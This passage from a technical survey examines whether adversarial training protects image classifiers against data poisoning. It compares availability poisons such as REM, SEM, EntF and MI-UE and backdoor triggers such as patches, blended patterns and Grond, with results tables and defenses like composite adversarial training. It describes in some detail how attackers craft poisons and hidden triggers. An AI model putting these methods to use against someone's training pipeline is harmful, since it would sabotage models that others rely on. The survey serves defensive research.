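| Poison | PGD training, 8/255 | 6/255 | 4/255 | 2/255 | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 92.0% | 94.5% |
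| Loss-raising | 82.7% | 85.5% | 88.1% | 22.5% | 11.2% |
| Loss-lowering | 84.6% | 85.4% | 84.3% | 52.8% | 24.2% |
| Autoregressive | 84.5% | 87.1% | 89.8% | 92.5% | 17.4% |
| Game-theoretic | 84.4% | 86.5% | 71.2% | 17.7% | 12.0% |

With a budget of 8/255, every poisoned model comes within three points of the clean model's accuracy. Halving the budget to 4/255 raises accuracy by about five points against the loss-raising and autoregressive poisons but lowers it by 13 against the game-theoretic one. At 2/255, the loss-raising poison works almost as well as it does with no defense. Overestimating the budget is therefore safer than underestimating it, since each extra level lowers accuracy on clean data by a little over one point, whereas a budget two levels too small can lower accuracy by more than 60.

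The autoregressive row seems to conflict with the earlier table, where this pattern was the hardest to remove with a small budget. The difference in norms probably explains it. A change of two levels in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 0.43. If the pattern again had a length of 1, 0.43 is close to the budget of 0.5 at which the pattern stopped working before.

Adversarial training can also fail when its budget is large enough but covers the wrong changes. Harshay Shah and others built a set of images that each place a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. Networks with standard training learn the digits and ignore the photographs. They score almost 100% on ordinary test images but only about 49%, roughly chance level, when the digits are random. Shah and others also trained networks adversarially with an L-infinity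 budget of 0.3 over the whole image, and accuracy with random digits stayed between 49% and 52%.

Tao and colleagues treated the digits as a poison and let the attack change the digit half of the image without limit, but not the photograph. Three networks trained this way scored between 88.6% and 91.2% with random digits. The original budget probably failed because a change of 0.3 of the brightness range can't turn a white stroke black but can hide much of what separates a car from a truck. This would have made the network rely even more on the digit. The repair worked because Tao and colleagues knew where the misleading feature was, which a defender facing an unknown poison would not know.

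One-Pixel Shortcut creates the same difficulty by changing only one pixel in each training image. It changes that pixel by much more than eight levels, so the original image lies outside the defender's L-infinity ball. In *APBench*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured 14.7% clean accuracy with standard training on these images and 15.0% with adversarial training. Compressing the training images as JPEGs before training raised clean accuracy to 78.5%.

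### How PGD training now ranks

In 2023, *APBench*, the first benchmark devoted to availability poisoning, ranked adversarial training behind simpler methods. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and much of the perturbation with it, did better than adversarial training against six of the nine attacks. UEraser-Max did better against eight, usually with over 90% accuracy compared with about 80% for adversarial training. It makes several randomly edited versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This resembles adversarial training, but it changes color and shape instead of taking gradient steps within a ball.

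Another approach, purification, cleans the images before training. *The Devil's Advocate* (2023) used a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then reconstructs it. Standard training on the cleaned images matched or beat adversarial training on the poisoned ones in most cases. The defender needs a pretrained diffusion model and has to trust the data it was trained on.

Some of these rankings change with the set-up. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023), adversarial training reached 83.0% to 84.7% accuracy against five attacks, and JPEG compression reached 81.3% to 84.7%. Both reached about 85% on clean data. UEraser-Max, the strongest method in *APBench*, reached only 62% to 73%. One possible reason is the length of training, since Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) note in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* that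 UEraser can need 200 passes through the data instead of 30.

The broadest recent comparison is in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026), which tests seven defenses against twelve earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. When its ResNet-18 results are averaged over the attacks, adversarial training ranks third at 64%, behind a diffusion-based purifier called ECLIPSE (79%) and JPEG compression (78%). The fourth-placed method reaches 56%. Excluding the two attacks that specifically target adversarial training raises its average to 68% but doesn't change its rank.

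On 100 classes of ImageNet, adversarial training does worse. Its accuracy averages 41% over four earlier attacks, which places it fourth of five defenses, while a UEraser-type method leads with 52%. Against random class patterns like P5, adversarial training reaches only 44.1%, compared with 55.3% for standard training on the poisoned images.

These figures may underrate adversarial training on CIFAR-10. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* used the default settings of Tao and colleagues' code, and its adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 69.7% on loss-lowering poisons. Zhu and colleagues, who matched the perturbation budget to the attack, got 84.6%. They also tested other defenses on five of the same fixed attacks. PGD training scored 84.1% to 84.6%, slightly more than image compression, at 80.8% to 83.1%. Purification with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and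 rebuilds it, scored 89.2% to 91.5%. Purification thus scored highest in both comparisons. Compression is about as accurate as well-tuned PGD training and takes far less computation, so a defender who expects only fixed attacks has little reason to prefer PGD.

In October 2026, Dang and colleagues called adversarial training "partially effective". They object that it covers only changes within an assumed norm and that a larger budget, chosen to match a stronger attack, lowers clean accuracy more. Their method learns which image edits raise the loss most and does not limit the size of a change in this way. On loss-lowering poisons it reached 80.0% accuracy with a ResNet-18, about five points below Zhu and colleagues' PGD training.

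## Poisons designed to withstand adversarial training

The attackers in the previous section did not account for adversarial training, so we can't tell from their results how well the defense works against an attacker who expects it. Since 2021, researchers have designed poisons to withstand PGD training, mostly to help people stop others from training on their photographs. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker and defender both have a perturbation budget of 8/255, the strongest of these poisons lowers the clean accuracy of PGD training from 85.1% to 70.6%. If the defender's budget is half the attacker's, clean accuracy can fall to about 30%.

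### When the attacker has the larger budget

In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) attributed the failure of earlier poisons to the networks used to generate them. Those networks had standard training and relied on non-robust features, so the poisons also contained non-robust features, which adversarial training teaches a model to ignore. Their attack, ADVIN, uses an adversarially trained surrogate (the attacker's stand-in for the defender's network). Changing this network's predictions requires robust features, which the defender's inner search can't easily remove.

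Like P1, ADVIN pairs each class with a fixed wrong class, but it adds robust features of that wrong class instead of faint patterns. The pairing has to be the same for the whole class. When Wang and colleagues picked a random wrong class for each photograph, adversarial training still worked.

ADVIN had a budget of 32/255, an eighth of the color range, while the defender trained with 8/255. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.1% to 56.5%. Two earlier poisons with the same budget left accuracy at 73.4% and 78.8%, so the size of the changes explains only part of the damage. The model also lost almost all its resistance to evasion, with accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack dropping from 51.7% to 0.6%.

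The theorem doesn't apply here, because the original photographs can lie outside the defender's balls. The training accuracy would also mislead the defender. During training, the model correctly classified over 95% of the attacked images, compared with about 70% on unpoisoned data. A defender would recognize such a high score as a warning sign only if they knew the normal accuracy for clean data of the same kind.

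A defender can respond by training with a larger budget. At 16/255, ADVIN has almost no effect on clean accuracy, which is 67.4% with the poison and 67.9% without it. But this is 17 points below what PGD training at 8/255 achieves on clean data. The theorem's condition does not hold until the budget reaches 32/255, and training at that budget loses most of the model's accuracy, leaving 32.5% with the poison and 34.5% without it.

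Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, adapted the loss-lowering poison instead. That poison makes images so easy to classify that a model learns little from them, but the inner search of adversarial training raises the loss again. Their attack, REM, looks for a change that keeps the loss low even after the defender's search:

```
min over δ_p of   max over δ_d of   L(θ, x + δ_p + δ_d, y)
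```

Here δ_p is the poison and δ_d is the defender's perturbation, each within its own budget. The parameters θ belong to a surrogate that the attacker trains adversarially at the same time.

Fu and colleagues show why REM needs a larger budget than the defender's. If the defender can move an image as far as the attacker did, the defender can choose δ_d = −δ_p, which restores the original image. The maximum loss over the defender's perturbations is then at least as high as the loss on the original, so no poison can push the attacked loss below it. The proof of the theorem uses the same step.

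With a poison budget of 8/255 and an adversarial training budget of 4/255, a ResNet-18 trained on REM-poisoned data reached 48.2% clean accuracy, compared with 89.5% when trained on unpoisoned data. Three earlier poisons left accuracy between 88.0% and 89.0%. With both budgets doubled, accuracy was 36.4% with REM and 84.8% without poisoning. The attacker also has to guess the defender's training budget. Against training at 4/255, a poison prepared for 2/255 left accuracy at 75.1%, and one prepared for 1/255 left it at 86.3%.

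REM uses adversarial examples twice, once to train the surrogate and once to shape the poison. In *Stable Unlearnable Example*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed each use in turn. With both in place, the defender's model reached 46.7% accuracy. Without adversarial training of the surrogate, accuracy rose to 88.3%, so the poison was nearly useless. Without adversarial examples in the shaping step, accuracy fell from 46.7% to 37.9%, so the poison was stronger. They hypothesize that worst-case perturbations resemble each other too much and the poison adapts to them too closely.

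Their successor to REM, SEM, therefore shapes the poison against random perturbations. With budgets of 8/255 and 4/255, it lowered accuracy to 31.9%, and it took about six hours to generate instead of 22. On photographs of ten people's faces, PGD training at 4/255 reached 50.6% accuracy on clean data and 11.1% on data poisoned with SEM, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The effect depends on the network, though, and a different image classifier, DenseNet-121, still reached 77.9% on CIFAR-10 with SEM, only about five points below its accuracy on clean data.

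A defender who can't raise the training budget can still smooth the images or include clean ones. In Fu and colleagues' tests with budgets of 16/255 and 8/255, smoothing the images before PGD training raised accuracy on REM data from 36.4% to between 62.1% and 68.7%, depending on the filter. Clean data help even more. When a fifth of the images were unpoisoned, PGD training reached 80.6% against ADVIN at 8/255 and 88.1% against REM at 4/255. Training on the clean fifth alone gave 74.0% and 79.4%, so keeping the poisoned images worked better than discarding them.

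### Entangled features at equal budgets

*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces EntF, an attack that contradicts what the paper calls a consensus that poisons can hardly harm adversarial training if the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's. The attacks described above were consistent with that view. With both budgets at 8/255, EntF lowers the accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 by 13.3 points, which is seven times the drop from earlier methods and as much as a defender would lose by discarding 83% of the training data.

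A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, its features, which the last layer uses to choose a class. In a trained network, the features of images from the same class form a cluster, and the average of the cluster is its centroid. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions of the EntF (entangled features) attack, both of which make these clusters overlap. EntF-push moves each training image's features away from the centroid of its own class, while EntF-pull moves them toward the centroid of the nearest other class. EntF removes part of what separates the classes, whereas ADVIN and REM plant a misleading pattern that is easy to learn.

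An example with one number per image shows why a matching budget doesn't prevent this. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common, every dog has the value 10, every cat has the value 0, and the attacker and defender each have a budget of 3. The attacker moves the dogs to 7 and the cats to 3. During training, the inner search can lower a dog's value to 4 or raise a cat's to 6. These ranges overlap, so every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 50%. On the original data, the ranges would not have overlapped, and a classifier could have reached zero adversarial error.

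One classifier might answer "dog" for every value above 3.5, and another might always answer "dog". Both have an adversarial error of exactly 50% on the poisoned data, so this measure does not distinguish them, even though on clean data the first is always right and the second is wrong about every cat. The theorem still holds, since neither has a clean error above 50%, but the attacker has raised the adversarial risk so high that the bound guarantees very little.

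For real photographs, the bound is loose even without an attack, because the CIFAR-10 network in the section on theory had an adversarial error of at least 53%. EntF's clean error is under 30%, well within the bound.

Raising the training budget is a poor defense against EntF, because larger perturbation balls overlap more. Wen and colleagues report that the attack still works at higher training budgets. In later tests by Zhu and colleagues, EntF lowered accuracy by about 9 to 12 points at every training budget from 2/255 to 8/255. On the same data, standard training reached 92.0%, while PGD training at 8/255 reached 75.7%. A defender who knew that the poison was EntF would do better without adversarial training. But the defender usually doesn't know, and Wen and colleagues show that a hybrid attack can harm both kinds of training at once.

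### Stability attacks on test-time robustness

Some defenders use adversarial training because they expect evasion attacks as well as poisoning. The stability attack that Tao and colleagues described in 2022 changes the training data slightly so that the trained model no longer resists evasion, even though its clean accuracy may be good.

In the two-Gaussian model, this happens when the attacker raises the weak features' mean for class +1 from 0.01 to 0.03. The inner attack, with a budget of 0.02, can no longer reverse them, so they appear robust and the model learns to rely on them. At test time their mean is 0.01 again, so an evasion attack with the same budget reverses them.

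| Training data | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under evasion (budget 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 0.02 | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Weak features strengthened | 0.02 | 92.1% | 48.9% |
| Weak features strengthened | 0.025 | 91.1% | 66.1% |
| Weak features strengthened | 0.03 | 84.1% | 83.6% |

The poison raises clean accuracy by eight points, so a defender who checked only that figure would think the data had improved. Robustness recovers fully once the training budget reaches 0.03, enough to cancel both the attacker's 0.02 and the features' natural 0.01. In general, the defender may need twice the usual budget (see the section on theory). On photographs, this lowers clean accuracy substantially. In Wang and colleagues' tests on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it fell from 85.1% to 67.9% when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255.

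### Mutual information and Bayes error

REM and SEM stop working when the defender's budget approaches the attacker's, and EntF barely affects standard training. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed an attack without either weakness. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero if the two are independent.

The estimated mutual information between a network's features for clean images and its features for the poisoned versions of the same images was 0.71 without poison and 0.67 with random noise, but between 0.56 and 0.64 for eight earlier poisons. Poisons that reduced it more also tended to lower accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This doesn't prove that the loss of information causes the loss of accuracy. Mutual information is also hard to estimate for data with many dimensions, though three other estimators showed similar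 trends.

Minimizing mutual information directly is also hard, so Zhu and colleagues proved an upper bound on it, assuming that the features of each class approximately follow a Gaussian distribution. The bound falls as the features within a class become more alike. Their attack, MI-UE, therefore gives the poisoned images of each class nearly identical features while keeping different classes apart. EntF, by contrast, makes different classes overlap.

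The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four attacks, all with a poison budget of 8/255.

| Poison | PGD training, 8/255 | 6/255 | 4/255 | 2/255 | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 92.0% | 94.5% |
| REM | 86.0% | 81.9% | 39.5% | 30.6% | 22.9% |
| SEM | 86.0% | 86.8% | 29.8% | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| EntF | 75.7% | 76.8% | 78.0% | 81.4% | 92.0% |
| MI-UE | 70.6% | 45.6% | 31.8% | 17.4% | 10.0% |

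REM and SEM do no harm at a training budget of 8/255, as Fu and colleagues' inequality would suggest. MI-UE lowers accuracy by 14.5 points at that budget and by 42 points at 6/255. A defender could halve the budget against most fixed attacks and gain accuracy, but reducing it from 8/255 to 6/255 against MI-UE lowers accuracy from 70.6% to 45.6%. Doubling the budget to 16/255 is unlikely to help either, since PGD training at that budget reached only 67.9% in Wang and colleagues' tests even without poison.

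Zhu and colleagues craft MI-UE against a network trained in the standard way, so the attack isn't specifically tuned to PGD training. A version tuned to PGD training might do even more damage.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, took an approach closer to EntF. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a distribution, and is above zero when the classes overlap. Their method estimates it by checking how often images with similar features have different labels, then changes the images within a budget of 8/255 to raise the estimate. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 5.7% to 24.5%.

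PGD training on these images reached 74.5% accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues report as 21.5 points below training on clean data. Their comparison appears to be with standard training, which reaches about 95%. PGD training at 8/255 usually reaches about 85% on clean CIFAR-10. If they trained with that budget, about half of the gap would normally occur with PGD training even on clean data, and the poison accounts for roughly ten points, a smaller drop than MI-UE causes.

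The guarantee behind "provably" in the title is also narrower than it seems. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, their search never lowers the estimated Bayes error of the training set, but this doesn't limit accuracy on clean images. If the attacker in the dog and cat example could move both animals to 5, no classifier could do better than 50% on the poisoned data, but one that splits the values at 5 would still classify clean images perfectly. Overlap also can't fully explain the damage, because standard training on the poisoned images had a clean error of 72%, far above the estimated Bayes error.

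One advantage of the method over REM and ADVIN is that it still works when half the data are clean. Standard training on the clean half of CIFAR-10 alone reached 91.2% accuracy, but only 69.7% when Zhang and colleagues added their poisoned half. A defender facing this attack would want to find and remove the altered images.

### Adversarial augmentation as a reply

UEraser, which Qin and others proposed in 2023, uses adversarial augmentation. It searches for the worst case among ordinary image edits instead of within a perturbation ball, so the defender doesn't have to match the attacker's budget. It distorts colors and brightness, applies random standard edits and shuffles the color channels.

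In Zhu and colleagues' tests, UEraser reached over 90% accuracy on several fixed poisons but did much worse on poisons that withstand PGD training. The table compares UEraser with image compression and purification by a diffusion model.

| Poison | PGD training, 8/255 | UEraser | Image compression | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 93.3% | 82.7% | 89.2% |
| REM | 86.0% | 69.6% | 82.6% | 86.3% |
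| SEM | 86.0% | 70.5% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| MI-UE | 70.6% | 67.1% | 81.4% | 86.2% |

PGD training with a matching budget beats UEraser on all three poisons. Purification does best in every poisoned row, and Zhu and colleagues list MI-UE's weakness against the best defenses as a limitation. The comparison favors compression and purification, however, because none of these attacks was designed to defeat them. Dang and colleagues argue that data owners can easily prepare for simple compression methods.

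A successful adaptive attack proves that the defense fails for the budgets, data and networks tested, but a failed attack proves much less, because another attacker may find a stronger one. In 2022, a defender with a matching budget could have cited REM's failure as evidence of safety, but EntF appeared the following year. Only a bound such as the theorem's covers attacks not yet invented. The bound applies to whatever poisoned data the defender has, but it requires a matching budget and a reliable estimate of the adversarial risk, and on CIFAR-10 it still allows a large clean error.

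Dang and colleagues argue that their framework can withstand adaptive attackers, but they do not test this. They first train a surrogate on the poisoned data until it relies on the planted pattern. They then run a gradient search over up to 18 kinds of edit to find combinations that raise the surrogate's loss, since these probably destroy the pattern. If an attacker made a pattern that survives conversion to grayscale, that edit would no longer raise the loss, and the search would shift to others. This works only if the attacker has overlooked at least one useful edit, and someone who knows the list could try to design a pattern that withstands all of them.

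Their results on fixed poisons already show that the method depends heavily on the pattern it has learned to remove. Edits learned on the loss-lowering poison gave only 22.1% accuracy on the autoregressive one. On a third poison, NTGA, accuracy was 55.0% with those edits and 85.9% after a new search on NTGA. UEraser, which uses a fixed set of edits, did better on all six poisons in the comparison, with accuracy between 83.9% and 90.2%.

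## Experiments with backdoor triggers

The theorem doesn't cover backdoors, and the informal argument that adversarial training removes them applies only to triggers that fit inside the defender's perturbation ball. Experiments on image classifiers seem to contradict each other. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that PGD training raised the attack success rate of a small patch from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues held the success rate of a similar patch to 3.0% with another kind of adversarial training. The results differ mostly because the two groups trained on different perturbations. Training on small changes to pixel values works against faint patterns spread over the whole image but usually fails against patches. Training on images whose pixels have been moved around stops patches but fails against most of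 the faint patterns.

### Patches under FGSM and PGD training

Weng and colleagues put a patch in the bottom-right corner of 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and kept their correct labels. The patch measured 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They deliberately made the attack weak. Earlier clean-label backdoors used an already trained network to make the trigger easier to learn, but they left this step out so that it wouldn't interfere with adversarial training.

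Weng and colleagues trained with PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets, and they repeated the experiment with FGSM in a supplement. Attack success is the share of patched test images that the model misclassifies as the target class.

| Dataset | Attack success, standard training | Attack success, FGSM training | Attack success, PGD training | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, PGD |
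|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 44.7% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 83.7% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 18.8% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

PGD training defended against evasion as usual, raising accuracy under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 48.9%. But it strengthened the backdoor on all three datasets, and FGSM training did so to a lesser degree. The supplement reports the same effect with L2 budgets and with networks twice as wide.

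PGD training also makes backdoor attacks more successful when the attacker poisons fewer images. A referee for NeurIPS 2020, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, pointed out that 5% of CIFAR-10 is half of the target class, which few attackers could alter. When only 1% of the training images carried the patch, attack success on CIFAR-10 rose from 15.2% with standard training to 88.9% with PGD training, a larger increase than at 5%. With a single altered pixel in 5% of the images, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. Someone who trains with PGD to resist evasion therefore makes backdoor attacks easier, because the attacker can use a smaller patch and fewer images.

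### The trigger as a robust feature

Weng and colleagues attribute this to robust features. A defender's perturbation of eight levels per pixel does not erase a patch that changes pixels by a hundred levels or more, and in the poisoned data the patch appears only on images of the target class. Because adversarial training discards non-robust features, the patch is one of the few reliable features left, and the network relies on it more than it would in standard training.

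Their direct evidence is limited. They compared saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, and found that the adversarially trained network relied more on shapes a person would recognize. One referee complained that this part of the argument rested on a single example image.

Another of their experiments fits the explanation better than they suggest. They made a trigger by setting the blue values in a small region to zero, and they call it non-robust because people can hardly see it. PGD training still raised the trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. But a trigger's robustness depends on the size of the change relative to the training budget, not on how visible it is to people. Lowering a blue value from 120 to zero is a change 15 times the budget of eight levels, so perturbations within the budget can't undo it, and the trigger is a robust feature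 by that standard.

Weng and colleagues present their result as a general trade-off, in which making a model more resistant to evasion makes it less resistant to backdoors. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020), which sums up the referees' views, questioned this framing and described the finding more narrowly. On its account, robust models rely on different features and so more readily pick up triggers that agree with the label. A general trade-off would make adversarial training a bad choice against any backdoor. The narrower version leaves open what happens when the trigger is not a robust feature, or when the defender trains on perturbations that can destroy it.

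### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

Gao and colleagues tested both possibilities by training ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with several kinds of perturbation, including the usual L-infinity changes and spatial ones. Spatial adversarial training shifts pixels slightly without changing their color values, so the image looks a little warped. The inner step searches for the shift that raises the loss most, within a budget that limits how far the pixels may move.

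Gao and colleagues added a 3-by-3 checkerboard patch to 0.5% of the training images, which kept their correct labels. Under L-infinity training, attack success rose with the budget and was still 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy had dropped to about 80%. It fell to nearly zero only at 16/255, with clean accuracy at about 70%. Spatial training with a budget of 0.025 cut attack success to 3.0% and kept clean accuracy at 84.2%. Gao and colleagues suspect that warping distorts the checkerboard too much for the network to rely on it.

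The results were reversed for a faint trigger over the whole image. The attacker blended a picture of Hello Kitty into 5% of the training images at 10% strength and changed their labels. L-infinity training at only 4/255 reduced attack success from 98.5% to 4.6%. A large picture is still recognizable after slight warping, and spatial training failed even at a budget of 0.1, four times the budget that stopped the patch.

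At this strength the blended trigger doesn't fit inside the ball, so the invariance argument can't explain why L-infinity training worked. More likely, the inner search weakens the pattern enough that the network does better by relying on the rest of the image. Similarly, in the two-Gaussian model, a defender's budget half the size of the attacker's was enough.

Gao and colleagues extended these tests in a 2023 journal version. L-infinity training at 8/255 nearly eliminated the blended backdoor at strengths up to 15% and greatly weakened it at 20%. Defending against a trigger made of faint sinusoidal stripes required 12/255, which left clean accuracy at about 78%. Spatial training could not remove that trigger. Both kinds of training worked against WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. Spatial training at 0.075 worked in most cases against patches with wrong labels, but not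 when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data.

Random perturbations would take much less compute than adversarial ones, since they need no gradients. Gao and colleagues compared the two at settings that gave similar clean accuracy.

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Standard | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Patch | Random spatial changes | 83.7% | 45.0% |
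| Patch | Adversarial spatial changes | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended | Standard | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended | Random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |
| Blended | Adversarial L-infinity changes, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Random changes weaken both backdoors, and they help far more than random noise did against most of the availability poisons on CIFAR-10. Stronger random warping lowered the patch attack's success rate to 9.9%, but it also lowered clean accuracy to 80.5%. The adversarial versions of these changes protect much better for the same loss of accuracy.

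### What the two studies still disagree about

Weng and colleagues and Gao and colleagues mostly agree where their experiments overlap. Both found that L-infinity adversarial training at ordinary perturbation budgets makes a clean-label patch attack more effective. Gao and colleagues call the earlier findings incomplete because they ignored the size of the budget. This is not quite fair, since the supplement by Weng and colleagues includes PGD training at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. In that test, the patch still succeeded 100% of the time, while clean accuracy fell to 62.8%.

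The results truly conflict only at this budget, where Weng and colleagues measured complete success for the attacker and Gao and colleagues measured almost none. The number of poisoned images may explain the difference. Weng and colleagues altered half of the target class, while Gao and colleagues altered a twentieth of it, and a trigger is much more useful for classification when it appears in half of a class's images. The networks and other training settings also differed, so this explanation is a guess. Either way, a larger L-infinity budget is an unreliable defense against patches, and at 16/255 it reduces accuracy more than spatial training does.

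*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) reports experiments on MNIST with an X-shaped trigger. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked 100% of the time after standard training and 0% after PGD training. At the highest poison rate tested, PGD training kept the backdoor's success rate to 5%. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Weng and colleagues, who found the opposite on the same dataset.

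The training errors suggest a reason. After PGD training, the network misclassified 2% of the training examples when the data were clean and 7% when an attacker had poisoned 5% of them. The increase equals the poisoned share, which is consistent with the poisoned digits having wrong labels that the network did not learn. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, the labels were correct, so the patch and the digit beneath it indicated the same class and the network could learn both.

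Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues also tried a dirty-label patch on CIFAR-10, and L-infinity training at 2/255 did not stop it. Adversarial training on MNIST usually uses a far larger perturbation budget, up to 0.3 of the brightness range, which can hide or imitate much more of a trigger.

### Composite adversarial training

A defender rarely knows what the trigger looks like. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of perturbation in what they call composite adversarial training. For each batch of images x with labels y, the trainer does the following:

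```
x1 = x with its pixels moved so as to raise the loss
x2 = x1 plus an L-infinity change that raises the loss further
update θ to lower L(θ, x2, y)
```

In the 2022 version, they used small budgets, 0.025 for the movement and 2/255 for the color values, to limit the loss of accuracy. They tested seven backdoors: three checkerboard or random patches, a clean-label patch attack strengthened with adversarial perturbations, two blended patterns and WaNet. The table compares the average results with those of four other defenses. Fine-pruning removes neurons from the trained network, and attention distillation retrains the network guided by a cleaned copy. Private training clips the gradients and adds noise to them. Anti-backdoor learning tries to identify the poisoned examples early in training and then makes the network unlearn them.

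| Defense | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 97.2% | 75.9% | 97.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.2% | 79.0% | 60.3% | 43.9% |
| Attention distillation | 88.2% | 7.8% | 61.8% | 20.8% |
| Private training | 70.7% | 75.5% | 23.2% | 48.0% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 80.5% | 61.2% | 64.3% | 45.1% |
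| Composite training | 81.6% | 2.4% | 56.2% | 5.5% |

Composite training has the lowest average attack success on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 no backdoor succeeded more than 5.5% of the time. Its main advantage is consistency. Anti-backdoor learning, for example, reduced one CIFAR-10 backdoor's success rate to 0% but left another's at 98.8%. Unlike fine-pruning and attention distillation, composite training also needs no clean data. A defender who has some clean images might still prefer attention distillation on CIFAR-10, where it is nearly seven points more accurate and attack success is only about five points higher.

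The weakest result was on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, where attacks using a blended random pattern still succeeded 22.9% of the time. Fine-pruning and anti-backdoor learning both kept that rate below 1%. Composite training also lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 13 on CIFAR-10.

Both halves of the method are necessary. With spatial changes alone, the blended trigger still succeeded about 80% of the time, and L-infinity changes alone did not stop the patch. Replacing the L-infinity changes with L2 ones made little difference. When the spatial changes were replaced with "perceptual" ones, which limit how different the image looks as measured by a neural network, the defense could not stop patches.

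The journal version uses larger perturbation budgets, 0.05 and 4/255, and makes each perturbation 80% adversarial and 20% random to recover some clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, this training lowered the success rate of every backdoor except the sinusoidal stripes to under 10%. When 5% or 10% of the training images had patches, it greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

These results support the caveat that adversarial training protects mainly against the patterns it was trained on, though the defender doesn't need to know the exact trigger. Neither a checkerboard nor Hello Kitty appeared in the perturbations. But the perturbations have to be of a kind that can damage the trigger. Composite training covers two broad families of trigger, and its results provide little evidence about triggers outside them.

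### Attackers who expect the defense

Gao and colleagues also looked for an attack that would survive adversarial training. Their attacker slightly perturbs 1% of the training images, all from the target class, aiming to make the trained model respond to a trigger patch that appears in none of the training images. The attacker adjusts the perturbations until, on a surrogate network, the gradient from training on the perturbed images points in a similar direction to the gradient that would teach the backdoor directly. During this process, the attacker periodically retrains the surrogate with adversarial training.

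This attack succeeded less than 3% of the time against L-infinity training at 8/255, with attacker budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Gao and colleagues suggest that the optimization problem was too hard to solve well. The result is therefore weak evidence for the defense, since a better search might succeed. The attack was not very strong even against standard training, where it succeeded only 48.7% of the time at the largest budget. It also targeted only L-infinity training, so these experiments did not test composite training against an adaptive attack.

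Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 8/255 made the clean-label backdoor in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) much less effective, along with the earlier attacks in the same comparison. The backdoor withstood adversarial training better after its designers built the defense into the procedure that generates the trigger.

Grond, the attack from *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, is a more direct problem for L-infinity training. Its trigger is a faint perturbation over the whole image, a type that L-infinity training handled well in the tests by Gao and colleagues. The attacker uses PGD to compute a single pattern that pushes images in general toward the target class, then adds it to training images of that class.

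| Network | Attack success, standard training | Attack success, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.0% | 89.7% | 88.6% |
| VGG16 | 90.1% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.1% | 64.3% | 86.7% |

Adversarial training weakened the backdoor somewhat, most in DenseNet-121, but left it usable in every network. The training did work against evasion, raising the ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 3.8% to 62.2%. The backdoor probably survived because its pattern carries real features of the target class, which adversarial training teaches a network to use. ADVIN exploited the same weakness to lower clean accuracy.

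Grond's attacker controls the training process as well as the data, and repeatedly shrinks the weights most closely tied to the backdoor to hide it. The experiment therefore shows that such a backdoor can coexist with adversarial training, but not that an attacker who can only tamper with the data would be as successful.

### Backdoors without a pattern

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a kind of natural image unrelated to the model's task, rather than an added pattern. Berta, Danner and colleagues built such backdoors in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) by adding a group of related classes from CIFAR-100 to one class of CIFAR-10. A model might learn to label every picture of a flower "truck". They did the same with Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a class from the rest of ImageNet as the trigger.

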